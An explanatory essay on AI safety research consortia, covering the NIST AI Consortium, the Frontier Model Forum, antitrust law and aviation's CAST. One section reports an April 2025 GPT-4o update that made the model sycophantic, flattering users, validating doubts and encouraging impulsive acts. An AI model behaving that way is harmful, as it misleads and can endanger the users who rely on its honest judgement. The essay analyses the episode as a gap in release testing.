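# Pre-competitive consortia for AI safety research: how universities, companies and government try to turn shared findings into practice

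## What a pre-competitive consortium is and what it is meant to solve

A pre-competitive consortium is a standing body whose members, many of them rivals in the same market, jointly fund or carry out research under a common agreement. Research is pre-competitive when rivals can share the results because none expects to gain a market advantage by keeping them private. US computer and semiconductor companies formed the first prominent consortia in the 1980s, and drug companies followed. Since 2023, AI developers, universities and governments have set up their own, partly for research on AI safety, which includes how to test whether a model is reliable and how to keep it under human oversight. Advocates expect shared research to reach everyday practice faster than research each organisation does alone.

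### Where competition begins

The term "pre-competitive" is used loosely. The glossary definition in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010) covers any collaboration among competitors towards goals that they can reach more effectively together and that may benefit everyone. In *Pre-Competition* (2016), Contreras and Vertinsky surveyed how the drug industry uses the term and found no single accepted definition. Some people define it by the type of work, including research tools and data but not products. Others go by whether the results become public, or whether a university or agency takes part.

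Their clearest example is the SNP Consortium of 1999, a two-year, $45 million project to map single-letter variations in human DNA, which researchers use as markers to look for the genetic causes of disease. Ten drug companies reportedly paid $3 million each, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, and two technology firms joined them. Members got no early access to the data. The consortium barred its academic researchers from patenting what they found, and it filed patent applications only to put each discovery on record and block later claims by others. It had aimed to identify up to 300,000 variations. By 2001, helped by unexpectedly large amounts of data from the public Human Genome Project, researchers had catalogued 1.4 million. Members could still patent any test or medicine they built with the map, so they remained free to compete on products.

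Companies can move the line between pre-competitive and competitive research. A Pfizer executive expected some of the firm's competitive areas to become pre-competitive in time, and one ambitious plan would have shared everything up to mid-stage clinical trials. On this view, Contreras and Vertinsky observe, the boundary is "an industry choice rather than an objective standard". It also depends on who draws it. Every drug company may regard a laboratory tool as a common input, but it is the main product of the firm that sells it. A company that sells tests for dangerous AI capabilities would be in the same position if a consortium shared such a test. The pre-competitive label also gives no legal protection. As of 2016, Contreras and Vertinsky could find no US antitrust statute, agency guidance or court decision that recognised it.

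*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, rests on the view that AI safety research is often pre-competitive. On this view, companies and nations compete over capabilities, but research on managing risks benefits all of them without much harm to their competitive positions, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. That is plausible for a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, since no developer wins customers by keeping such a test secret. It is much less plausible for reliability, because the first company to remove doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would have something valuable to sell. The same document names those doubts as leading obstacles to the use of agents.

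### How a consortium differs from similar bodies

A trade association speaks for an industry to governments and the public, and any research it pays for is secondary. A standards body writes specifications for products or processes, often drawing on others' findings. A regulator can compel companies to act, whereas a consortium's members join by choice and can leave.

A consortium is structured differently from a bilateral research contract, in which one company typically pays one laboratory to answer the company's own question. De Vrueh and Crommelin (2017), in *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, call such contracts vertical and contrast them with horizontal partnerships, in which several companies, universities and public bodies pool money and expertise on a shared problem. Rivals can also cooperate directly without a consortium. In 2025 OpenAI and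 Anthropic ran a joint evaluation of publicly released models with no standing body behind it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, treats the evaluation as a sign of what laboratories can do together.

US law also helps define what counts as pre-competitive. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures milder antitrust treatment. It covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, but excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would like AI companies to be able to agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Such a pause would limit production, so members of a research consortium could not assume that the Act covers it.

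### Why findings stay where they are made

Universities, AI companies and government institutes all produce safety findings, and each has gaps that another could fill. Academics have time and the freedom to publish, but they seldom have inside access to the most advanced models or see how people use them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. Those figures cover only published work, and companies may know a great deal about their deployed systems that they never publish, which is part of the problem.

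Companies have the models and the usage records, but they are short of time. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he complained that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead uses the remark to illustrate how competition puts pressure on safety work. Government bodies have authority that universities and companies lack, because they can write a test into a rule or a purchasing contract. Even a specialised institute such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models and funds safety research, depends on developers for much of its access.

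*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a coordination problem among developers, outside evaluators and regulators. If 20 organisations each deal separately with all the others, they need 190 relationships (20 × 19 ÷ 2), but only 20 if they all deal with one central body. The paper also points to misallocated effort, barriers to sharing knowledge, and incentives that could push evaluators into a race to the bottom.

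A consortium is more useful when the main problem is scattered or missing knowledge than when companies already know what to do and have not done it. There is evidence of the second problem too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For child sexual abuse material, it describes the science as comparatively mature and the bottleneck as standardisation and adoption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks. On risk treatment, or what a company does about a risk it has found, the ceiling already set by peers was 54%, and the median company scored 33 percentage points below it.

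A gap that wide could reflect companies' choices more than what is feasible, though firms with less capable models may face less pressure to write detailed plans. For other tasks, such as deciding how much risk is tolerable and measuring it, the methods may not exist yet. There is also little research on how to close the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how to encourage or enforce the adoption of safeguards among the questions that lack evidence.

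### A slow case: tests for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are wrong or their plans are harmful. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a set of tests for it in December 2022. More than two years later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

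OpenAI's account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May 2025 and is unusually specific about the cause. The company's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that work part of the release process. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

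Within weeks of the public failure, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The evaluation method had been public for 28 months without becoming a release check at OpenAI. In August 2025, the *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for OpenAI's next major model, listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for an update launched on 3 October, described new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance.

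The delay is a problem for the usual argument for consortia, because neither secrecy nor a lack of research explains it. A rival had published tests, and OpenAI had relevant work in-house. OpenAI lacked a rule requiring it to take the result into account when deciding whether to release.

### The adoption chain

Adoption, in the sense that matters here, is the regular use of a research result in a company's development process or in an agency's rules, tests or purchasing. Attending a workshop or endorsing a document does not count. The claim that consortia speed up adoption then becomes a chain of six links, each of which leaves evidence that an outsider could look for:

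1. Shared choice of problem. Members agree on what to work on, and the agreement shows in their budgets or staff time.
2. Shared work. People from more than one member produce a test, dataset or method together.
3. Trust in the result. Members who did not produce it, and ideally outsiders, accept it as sound.
4. Adaptation to local systems. Engineers make it run on their own company's models and software, or officials fit it to their own procedures.
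5. Authorisation. Someone with the power to do so makes it part of a release decision, a rule or a contract.
6. Routine use. Staff apply it to the next model, and the one after that, without anyone having to argue for it again.

A consortium could plausibly shorten the first three links. It gives members one place to agree on priorities, lets them split the cost of the work, and exposes results to rivals who have reason to look for faults. It could also help with adaptation by supplying working code or sending people who know the method. These benefits are not guaranteed. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, a study of options for the ultraviolet disinfection industry, lists choosing projects and transferring results to participants among the known difficulties of consortia.

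Members may also want different things. In a discussion recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Frameworks for Collaboration* (2011), Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, described a medical consortium in which academics wanted papers, companies wanted products and government scientists argued over the benefit to public health. Participants also faced the question of whether industry representatives could speak for their companies.

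A consortium cannot authorise decisions on its members' behalf. A researcher may help design an excellent test, but someone else at their company decides what to release. In the GPT-4o case, a shared test with an agreed threshold might have given the uneasy testers a number to set against the favourable user data, but it would not have given them the power to block the release. Agency officials also need legal powers and a procedure before they can require anything. Routine use of a test depends on budgets and managers inside each organisation, although a consortium can keep the test up to date so that people have less reason to drop it.

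Quick progress in the early stages is therefore weak evidence that findings will reach routine use quickly. A fair test would compare how long a consortium's results take to reach routine use with how long similar results take when one organisation publishes them alone. This comparison is hard because companies that join a safety consortium may be the ones that would have adopted the methods anyway.

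### The call for a "SEMATECH for AI"

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, makes a prominent case for such a consortium in *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum. His model is SEMATECH, which 14 US chip companies and the federal government formed in the late 1980s to catch up with Japan. "We're in dire need of a SEMATECH for AI," he writes. It should be "narrow in scope, time-limited, and disciplined by real private capital", and should not become a regulator or a permanent bureaucracy. It would "fund pre-competitive research that the market undersupplies", share the results widely and close once it had finished. Frazier expects it to reduce duplicated work among companies, universities and nonprofits.

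Frazier's proposal covers AI research in general. The consortium would study alternatives to large language models, develop evaluations of what models can do, and advance the frontier of AI so that the United States keeps pace with its rivals. Only the evaluations bear directly on safety. Frontier work is also the hardest to call pre-competitive, since more capable models are what the leading companies sell. The 2023 plan by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which Frazier co-wrote, fits AI safety more closely because it kept to risk evaluations. It would have brought developers and outside evaluators into one international body.

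The time limit is also a difficulty for safety research, because safety tests go out of date as models change and someone else would have to maintain them after the consortium closed. A time limit suits jobs with an end point, such as mapping genetic markers or regaining a lost lead in manufacturing.

Existing AI consortia differ most obviously in who runs them, and this affects which steps in turning findings into practice they can influence. A consortium run by a government is closer to official rules and purchasing, and one run by companies is closer to the people who decide on releases. One run by a university has neither advantage, though it may find it easier to publish results that members dislike.

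| Kind | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Government-run | NIST AI Consortium (AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026) | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology brings companies, universities and other groups together to develop ways of measuring and testing AI. |
| University-run | Stanford University's membership programme | Companies pay to join, and the university's researchers do the work. |
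| Company-run | Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI developers exchange safety practices and fund research through a body they set up themselves. |

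## What members share, who pays and who owns the results

Rivals who want to do safety research together have to agree on what each will reveal, how to split the cost and who can use the results. They also have to comply with competition law, because regulators scrutinize agreements between rivals.

### Which research rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines cooperation between rival states such as the United States and China, an especially hard version of the problem. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper assesses four areas of research against these risks and leaves the benefits for others to study.

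| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

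Protocols are the easiest to share because writing one mostly draws on knowledge that both sides already have. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The parties can restrict the check to facts they have agreed to reveal, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations are harder to share. Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge that a state may not want to hand over, and the test also gives anyone who wants that capability a score to aim for.

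Companies in the same country worry less than states do about military secrets and more about trade secrets and lawsuits. They risk little by sharing their practices for risk assessment, outside audits, staff background checks and red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), or their rules that stop an employee from releasing a model alone. Sharing evaluations and alignment methods is riskier, as it is between states, because they can reveal how to get better performance from a model.

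Bucknall and colleagues place a common definition of an AI incident among the protocols, where the risk is minimal. A company also risks little by agreeing to a definition, but a completed report on its own failure could end up as evidence in court. Similarly, developers can agree on standards for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, while each keeps the details of its own defences private. Cybersecurity firms often publish general advice and exchange the details in smaller groups. An AI consortium could do the same, although outsiders would then get only the less useful information.

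Methods that make a model both safer and more useful are the most awkward to share. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as an example of safety work that also improves performance. A company that finds a better version may get a model that refuses more dangerous requests and follows ordinary instructions better, so sharing the method would help competitors improve their products.

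Even testing can have this effect. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators look for prompts that improve its performance. One such prompt, "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

A consortium will find it easier to share a test than the training method that helps a model pass it. Anthropic published its tests for sycophancy, but OpenAI presented reduced sycophancy as one of GPT-5's main advances, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the training details to itself. Members could release such methods after a delay, or share evidence that a method works while keeping its details private. Either option would slow down the companies that most need the methods.

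### When joining pays

In a hypothetical example, five AI companies need the same safety evaluation, and each could build it alone for $2 million, or $10 million in all. A shared version would cost $3 million to build because it has to work on every company's systems, and the consortium would spend another $1 million on staff, lawyers and meetings. Each company would then spend $300,000 adapting the evaluation to its own models. The total would be $5.5 million, or $1.1 million per company.

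In general, joining is cheaper than building alone when

K/n + a < C

where K is the consortium's bill ($4 million), n is the number of members, a is the cost of adaptation ($0.3 million) and C is the cost of building alone ($2 million). Two members would pay $2.3 million each and would do better apart. Three would pay about $1.63 million each, so the consortium needs at least three members.

If the consortium publishes its results, a company can also free ride by staying out, waiting for the results and paying only to adapt them. Waiting has a cost, D, because the outsider may get the results later and has no say in the design. If the others will go ahead anyway, waiting is cheaper when D is less than each member's share, K/n. With five members, K/n is $800,000. If the consortium publishes at once and D is only $200,000, a company saves $600,000 by staying out.

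The consortium can survive even if every company reasons like this. Companies can drop out until three remain, but each of those three knows that if it leaves, the project will end and it will face a $2 million bill of its own. All five would rather be one of the two outsiders, who spend $500,000 each including the cost of waiting, so the project can stall for a long time while each company waits for the others to commit.

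Members can keep the results to themselves for a while, which makes waiting more expensive for companies that haven't joined. For example, if a year of early access is worth $500,000 to each company, a company that waits a year for the results gives up that amount. A government could also pay half the consortium's costs.

| Arrangement with five members | Each member's share of the bill | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
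|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication, no public money | $800,000 | $200,000 | Wait |
| A year's early access for members | $800,000 | $700,000 | Wait |
| Immediate publication, half public funding | $400,000 | $200,000 | Wait |
| Early access and half public funding | $400,000 | $700,000 | Join |

With these numbers, the two measures are enough only when combined, but taxpayers would then be paying for safety results that the public and other developers could not see for a year.

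Members could pay different fees. If the two largest companies paid $1.1 million each and the three smaller ones $600,000 each, the consortium would still collect its $4 million. At that lower fee, the smaller companies would join even without public money, provided they got early access. The larger ones would join only if waiting cost them more than $1.1 million, which is plausible if they have more models to test.

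The example also assumes that each company would build the evaluation if it had to. A company that expected only $900,000 of benefit would go without the test rather than spend $1.1 million to join. Half public funding would cut its cost to $700,000 and make joining worthwhile. This situation may be common in safety research because much of the benefit of a good test goes to people outside the company. It is a stronger argument for public money than the saving from avoiding duplicate work. Companies sometimes pay for public results without either inducement, as the drug companies in the SNP Consortium did when they gave up early access.

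### The NIST AI Consortium: contributions in kind

Companies that join the NIST AI Consortium sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a US contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside organisations. By law the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA, but it cannot pay its non-federal partners. A partner can negotiate a licence to inventions that the laboratory's employees make during the work, and the government keeps the right to use those inventions.

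NIST (2026) gave the consortium its present name in a notice of 29 May 2026 and invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models to join. The more than 280 organisations that had taken part under the old name did not have to reapply, though NIST could ask them to sign amended agreements reflecting the consortium's new direction. Organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA may be able to join under a separate agreement.

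According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, foreign organisations can apply to join but individuals cannot, and NIST screens every applicant. The FAQs mention no membership fee, so members will probably contribute mainly staff time, data, models or tools instead of money. Having no fee removes one barrier for universities and small firms, but it also means that a company can join without committing much, so membership alone is poor evidence that it takes the work seriously.

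Each organisation must name in its agreement everyone who contributes, including informal or temporary helpers and people who never deal with NIST or the other members. A newcomer can't start contributing until NIST returns a signed amendment. These rules let NIST know who is taking part, which matters for a group on chemical and biological security. They also make it harder for a member company to bring in one of its own engineers who knows how its release tests work. Anyone can use a published result without being named, so the rules burden joint research but not later adoption.

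NIST also controls what members can say in public. They may use one prescribed statement, which describes the collaboration and says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any that it uses. They can also repost NIST's announcements. Members send drafts of outside pieces, such as newspaper opinion articles, to NIST, whose staff review them and clear them with the press office.

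The restrictions make it difficult for a company to use its membership as a seal of approval, but they could also discourage criticism. The FAQs do not specify which articles need clearance, so a university researcher who thinks the consortium is choosing weak tests might reasonably wonder whether an article saying so would need approval.

### Stanford: paid membership and public results

The Stanford Center for AI Safety charges companies for membership and openly offers them a reputational benefit. Its *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure dated 5 February for prospective corporate partners, sets out three membership tiers.

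| Tier | Annual fee | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Invitations to talks and the annual summit, discounts on selected executive courses, and display of its logo |
| Associate | $150,000 | The above, plus access to students for recruitment, a yearly meeting with faculty, a spotlight at the summit and engagement with one research theme |
| Strategic | $300,000 | The above, with two research themes and two faculty meetings a year, plus contact with several research groups, named support for research or a scholar, and keynote recognition at the summit |

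Associate and Strategic members can add a visiting scholar. Companies renew their membership annually, but the centre would like them to commit for three years, which costs $900,000 at the top tier.

The Stanford centre shares all member-funded research with every member and the public, and any software it releases is open source. A company that pays nothing can therefore read the same papers and run the same code. Stanford deals with this free riding by selling things it can withhold from outsiders, such as contact with faculty and a chance to recruit students.

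Members also get some influence over the research. They can ask that additional funding support a particular area or a named professor's work, but the programme director decides where the money goes. The sales brochure goes further, promising "direct influence on research direction" and saying that Strategic members work with faculty to define flagship projects.

One objection is that companies are paying to improve their reputation. The brochure lists "brand positioning" among the reasons to join, because association with the centre "signals your organization's commitment to responsible AI to regulators, customers, and the public". A Supporter has its logo displayed without engaging with any research theme. Nothing in the list of benefits requires members at any tier to use the findings.

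Open publication prevents a sponsor from keeping a useful method for itself and lets outside researchers check the quality of the work. Even if a company pays mainly for appearances, others can use the research it funds. But publication cannot correct a bias in the choice of topics. A sponsor can steer its extra money away from awkward questions, and publication won't reveal the studies that the centre never did. Publication also doesn't show whether members have changed their own products, so the centre could ask each member to report every year which results it had put into use.

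The brochure names Torc Robotics and Accenture as core members and NRI as an associate, and lists Ford, Siemens, GE Global Research and IBM among the centre's other sponsors. It lists none of the developers of the most capable language models, although the centre advertises its expertise in such models. The fees are small for those developers, so price is unlikely to be the reason they are absent. The most direct way for Stanford's research to reach practice seems to be through companies that build vehicles and industrial systems or advise other businesses.

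### What competition law allows

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price fixing, dividing up markets and most limits on output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever the companies say in their defence. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases.

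Under the rule of reason, safety does not excuse every restraint on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. Companies that develop a test together are in a much better position, because they can argue that collaboration makes research quicker and cheaper.

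The National Cooperative Research and Production Act further reduces members' antitrust risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract to carry out a qualifying joint venture. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC can limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. A venture that wins may also recover its legal fees. Felstead thinks jointly designing red-teaming protocols and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify.

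The Act does not give immunity. It excludes agreements to allocate markets or restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, as well as exchanges of information on prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably require. Its protection covers making or performing a contract, so an informal exchange between two safety teams may not be covered. Consortium members would be wise to sign a written agreement, notify the agencies and avoid discussing launch dates and prices. When they test unreleased models, however, a rival may still be able to work out what is coming and when.

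Agreements to pause development carry much more antitrust risk than shared research, and how much depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines four versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A company that stops on its own, without any agreement, is unlikely to break the law. A contract that requires every company to stop when one model fails a test looks like a limit on output. If a common auditor tells each company when to stop, a court might apply the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still hold back another company's product. If a law requires the pause, companies that comply do not violate antitrust law.

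European Union law has a similar ban on restrictive agreements, but Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts joint research that meets certain conditions. Competitors generally qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% and all have full access to the final results for further research and for use. The exemption does not cover agreements that limit output. Companies above the 25% limit have to assess their agreement individually, as a consortium of the leading AI developers probably would. The United Kingdom has a similar research exemption. The access rule also affects ownership, because members that want the automatic exemption cannot let one sponsor keep the results from the rest.

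### Does legal doubt hold back safety research?

Felstead concedes that most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge. He worries that companies will avoid it anyway, because an investigation is expensive even for those who win. He notes that Anthropic asked in 2024 for guidance on what it could do with its rivals. Felstead also suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their joint evaluation to public models. Secrecy about unreleased products would explain this equally well.

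AI companies have worked together on safety despite fears about antitrust law. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing law gives companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

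On 18 September, however, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development (*Buist v. Anthropic*, discussed in Hetzscholdt, 2026). The lawsuit makes the fear of litigation more credible, but the alleged pact is very different from publishing a shared test.

There are several proposals for reducing the doubt:

- **Amend the research Act.** Felstead would let companies restrict output for a limited time in response to specific safety triggers, under a transparent process that others could review.
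- **Exempt the exchange of information.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that exchange information on cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for risks from advanced AI models in May 2025, with a power for the agencies to seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The old research "safety zone" required at least three other independent research efforts that could serve as close substitutes, so it would have done little for a consortium containing most of the leading developers.
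- **Ask for a business review.** Companies can describe a proposed collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. It may decline to answer, and a favourable answer describes only its present intentions.

Congress has taken up the exemption for information sharing. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that a bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would protect AI companies that share information on threats. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the two agencies were working on new guidelines. Guidelines are easier to revise than a statute, but they do not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

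The companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown as well as exchange information, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that established companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He does not object to all collaboration, since in 2024 he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines.

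There is good reason to suspect that technical cooperation between competitors can become collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology to clean diesel exhaust. Engineers from the companies met regularly to discuss technical questions, and the companies used those contacts to avoid competing to clean emissions better than the law required. The AI equivalent would be a group of developers that agreed on a safety test and also agreed, openly or otherwise, not to go beyond it.

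In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities should get special legal protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies accepted safety as a justification for harming competition, they might end up weighing many other social and economic goals the same way. The Chamber is a business lobby and the published answers are anonymous, but they include a call for binding regulation of AI, so the panel was not simply repeating the industry's position.

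These objections are stronger against a joint slowdown than against shared research. A consortium that publishes its tests, lets members go beyond them and notifies the agencies has little need for a new exemption. Members who are still nervous can ask the Justice Department for a business review of the agreement without waiting for Congress.

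## Forums in which competitors and agencies exchange findings

Many rivals that agree to share research do so through a forum, which is a recurring meeting or working group where members compare findings, incidents and methods. US aviation has had a prominent one since the 1990s, and leading AI companies set up their own in 2023.

### How the aviation forum works

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) dates from 1997, when a White House commission called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. According to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, CAST adopted a matching goal of an 80% reduction in the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 2007. Its members include airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so competing airlines discuss safety problems with the agency that can fine them.

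Slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describe how CAST turns evidence into recommendations. One team studies a type of accident and identifies what contributed to it. Another designs remedies, which CAST calls safety enhancements, and CAST weighs the risk each would remove against its cost. Approved remedies go into a master plan. The Joint Implementation Measurement Data Analysis Team then measures whether they are working and watches for new risks. If an incident has causes that the plan doesn't cover, CAST develops another remedy. SKYbrary lists 127 safety enhancements.

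CAST worked mainly from accident investigations at first, but there was less to learn from crashes as they became rarer. In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which pools records of ordinary flights. Airlines contribute flight recorder data and voluntary reports in which pilots and other staff describe mistakes. The FAA adds data such as radar tracks. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that CAST also planned to bring in maintenance records and more regional airlines.

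Airlines would not share this material if it could be used against them. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the data and removes details that identify an airline or crew before sharing results. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't look up a particular rival's results. The programme's rules bar the FAA from using the data to punish anyone, and federal law limits public disclosure of safety information that companies volunteer. According to a document published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, voluntary reporting has improved training, operations and maintenance.

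### One hazard: flying into the ground

In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The aircraft was working properly. Its warning device measured the distance to the ground directly below, so it gave the crew little notice of a mountain ahead. A newer device compared the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and could warn much earlier. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) put the new device in its plan, along with better training and cockpit procedures. In 2000 the FAA made the device compulsory and gave airlines until 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft.

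Pooled flight-recorder data later also showed that terrain warnings clustered in particular places, often where controllers were directing aircraft low over high ground. An airline with only a few of these warnings could easily have dismissed each as a false alarm. CAST responded with a plan for airlines to update their warning equipment and for the FAA to review the minimum altitudes that controllers used and design better approach paths. Analysts could then use the same data to check whether the warnings became less frequent.

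Airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily, but the FAA can make one mandatory, as it did with the terrain device. The agency can also change its own procedures when a hazard comes from how controllers direct traffic.

### How much of the improvement belongs to the forum

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. SKYbrary gives the same percentage but dates it to 2007 and credits only the measures of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), whereas the FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

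The terrain device shows how hard it is to divide the credit. A manufacturer invented it, accident investigators recommended it after the Cali crash, and some airlines had begun to install it before the FAA required it. CAST, the manufacturer, the investigators and the FAA could all claim credit for the same avoided crashes. The 83% figure therefore reflects everything that changed, and CAST's share is unknown. Comparing early and late adopters of a measure among airlines would give a better estimate, at least for measures that no rule required.

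CAST's next goal was to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025. Fatal crashes were by then so rare that one accident could decide whether CAST met the goal. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Some of the evidence came from voluntary reporting programmes, but this mature system for sharing data did not ensure that officials acted on a warning in time.

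### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the forum's director delivered to Congress in June, lists the same six members. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not among them.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, applicants must show that they can develop or deploy the most capable models at scale. They must also have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of funding. Outside experts join some working groups, but no university or government agency is a member. The member companies choose remedies among themselves and can brief officials afterwards, unlike in CAST, where the regulator helps choose them.

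The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If members supplied all the 2025 revenue, they paid an average of $500,000 each, which is more than Stanford's top membership fee but very little for companies of this size. Four of the six board members worked in policy, public affairs or global affairs. They may be able to commit their companies to a common position, but other executives probably decide whether to hold back a model.

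The Frontier Model Forum had produced 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to its *Publications*. They cover subjects such as how to assess dangerous capabilities, when to call in outside assessors and how to secure AI agents. One brief proposes that companies publish some results of biological safety tests, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest internal.

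All six members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange sensitive findings. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities**, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as attempts to break into a company's systems and steal or tamper with a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

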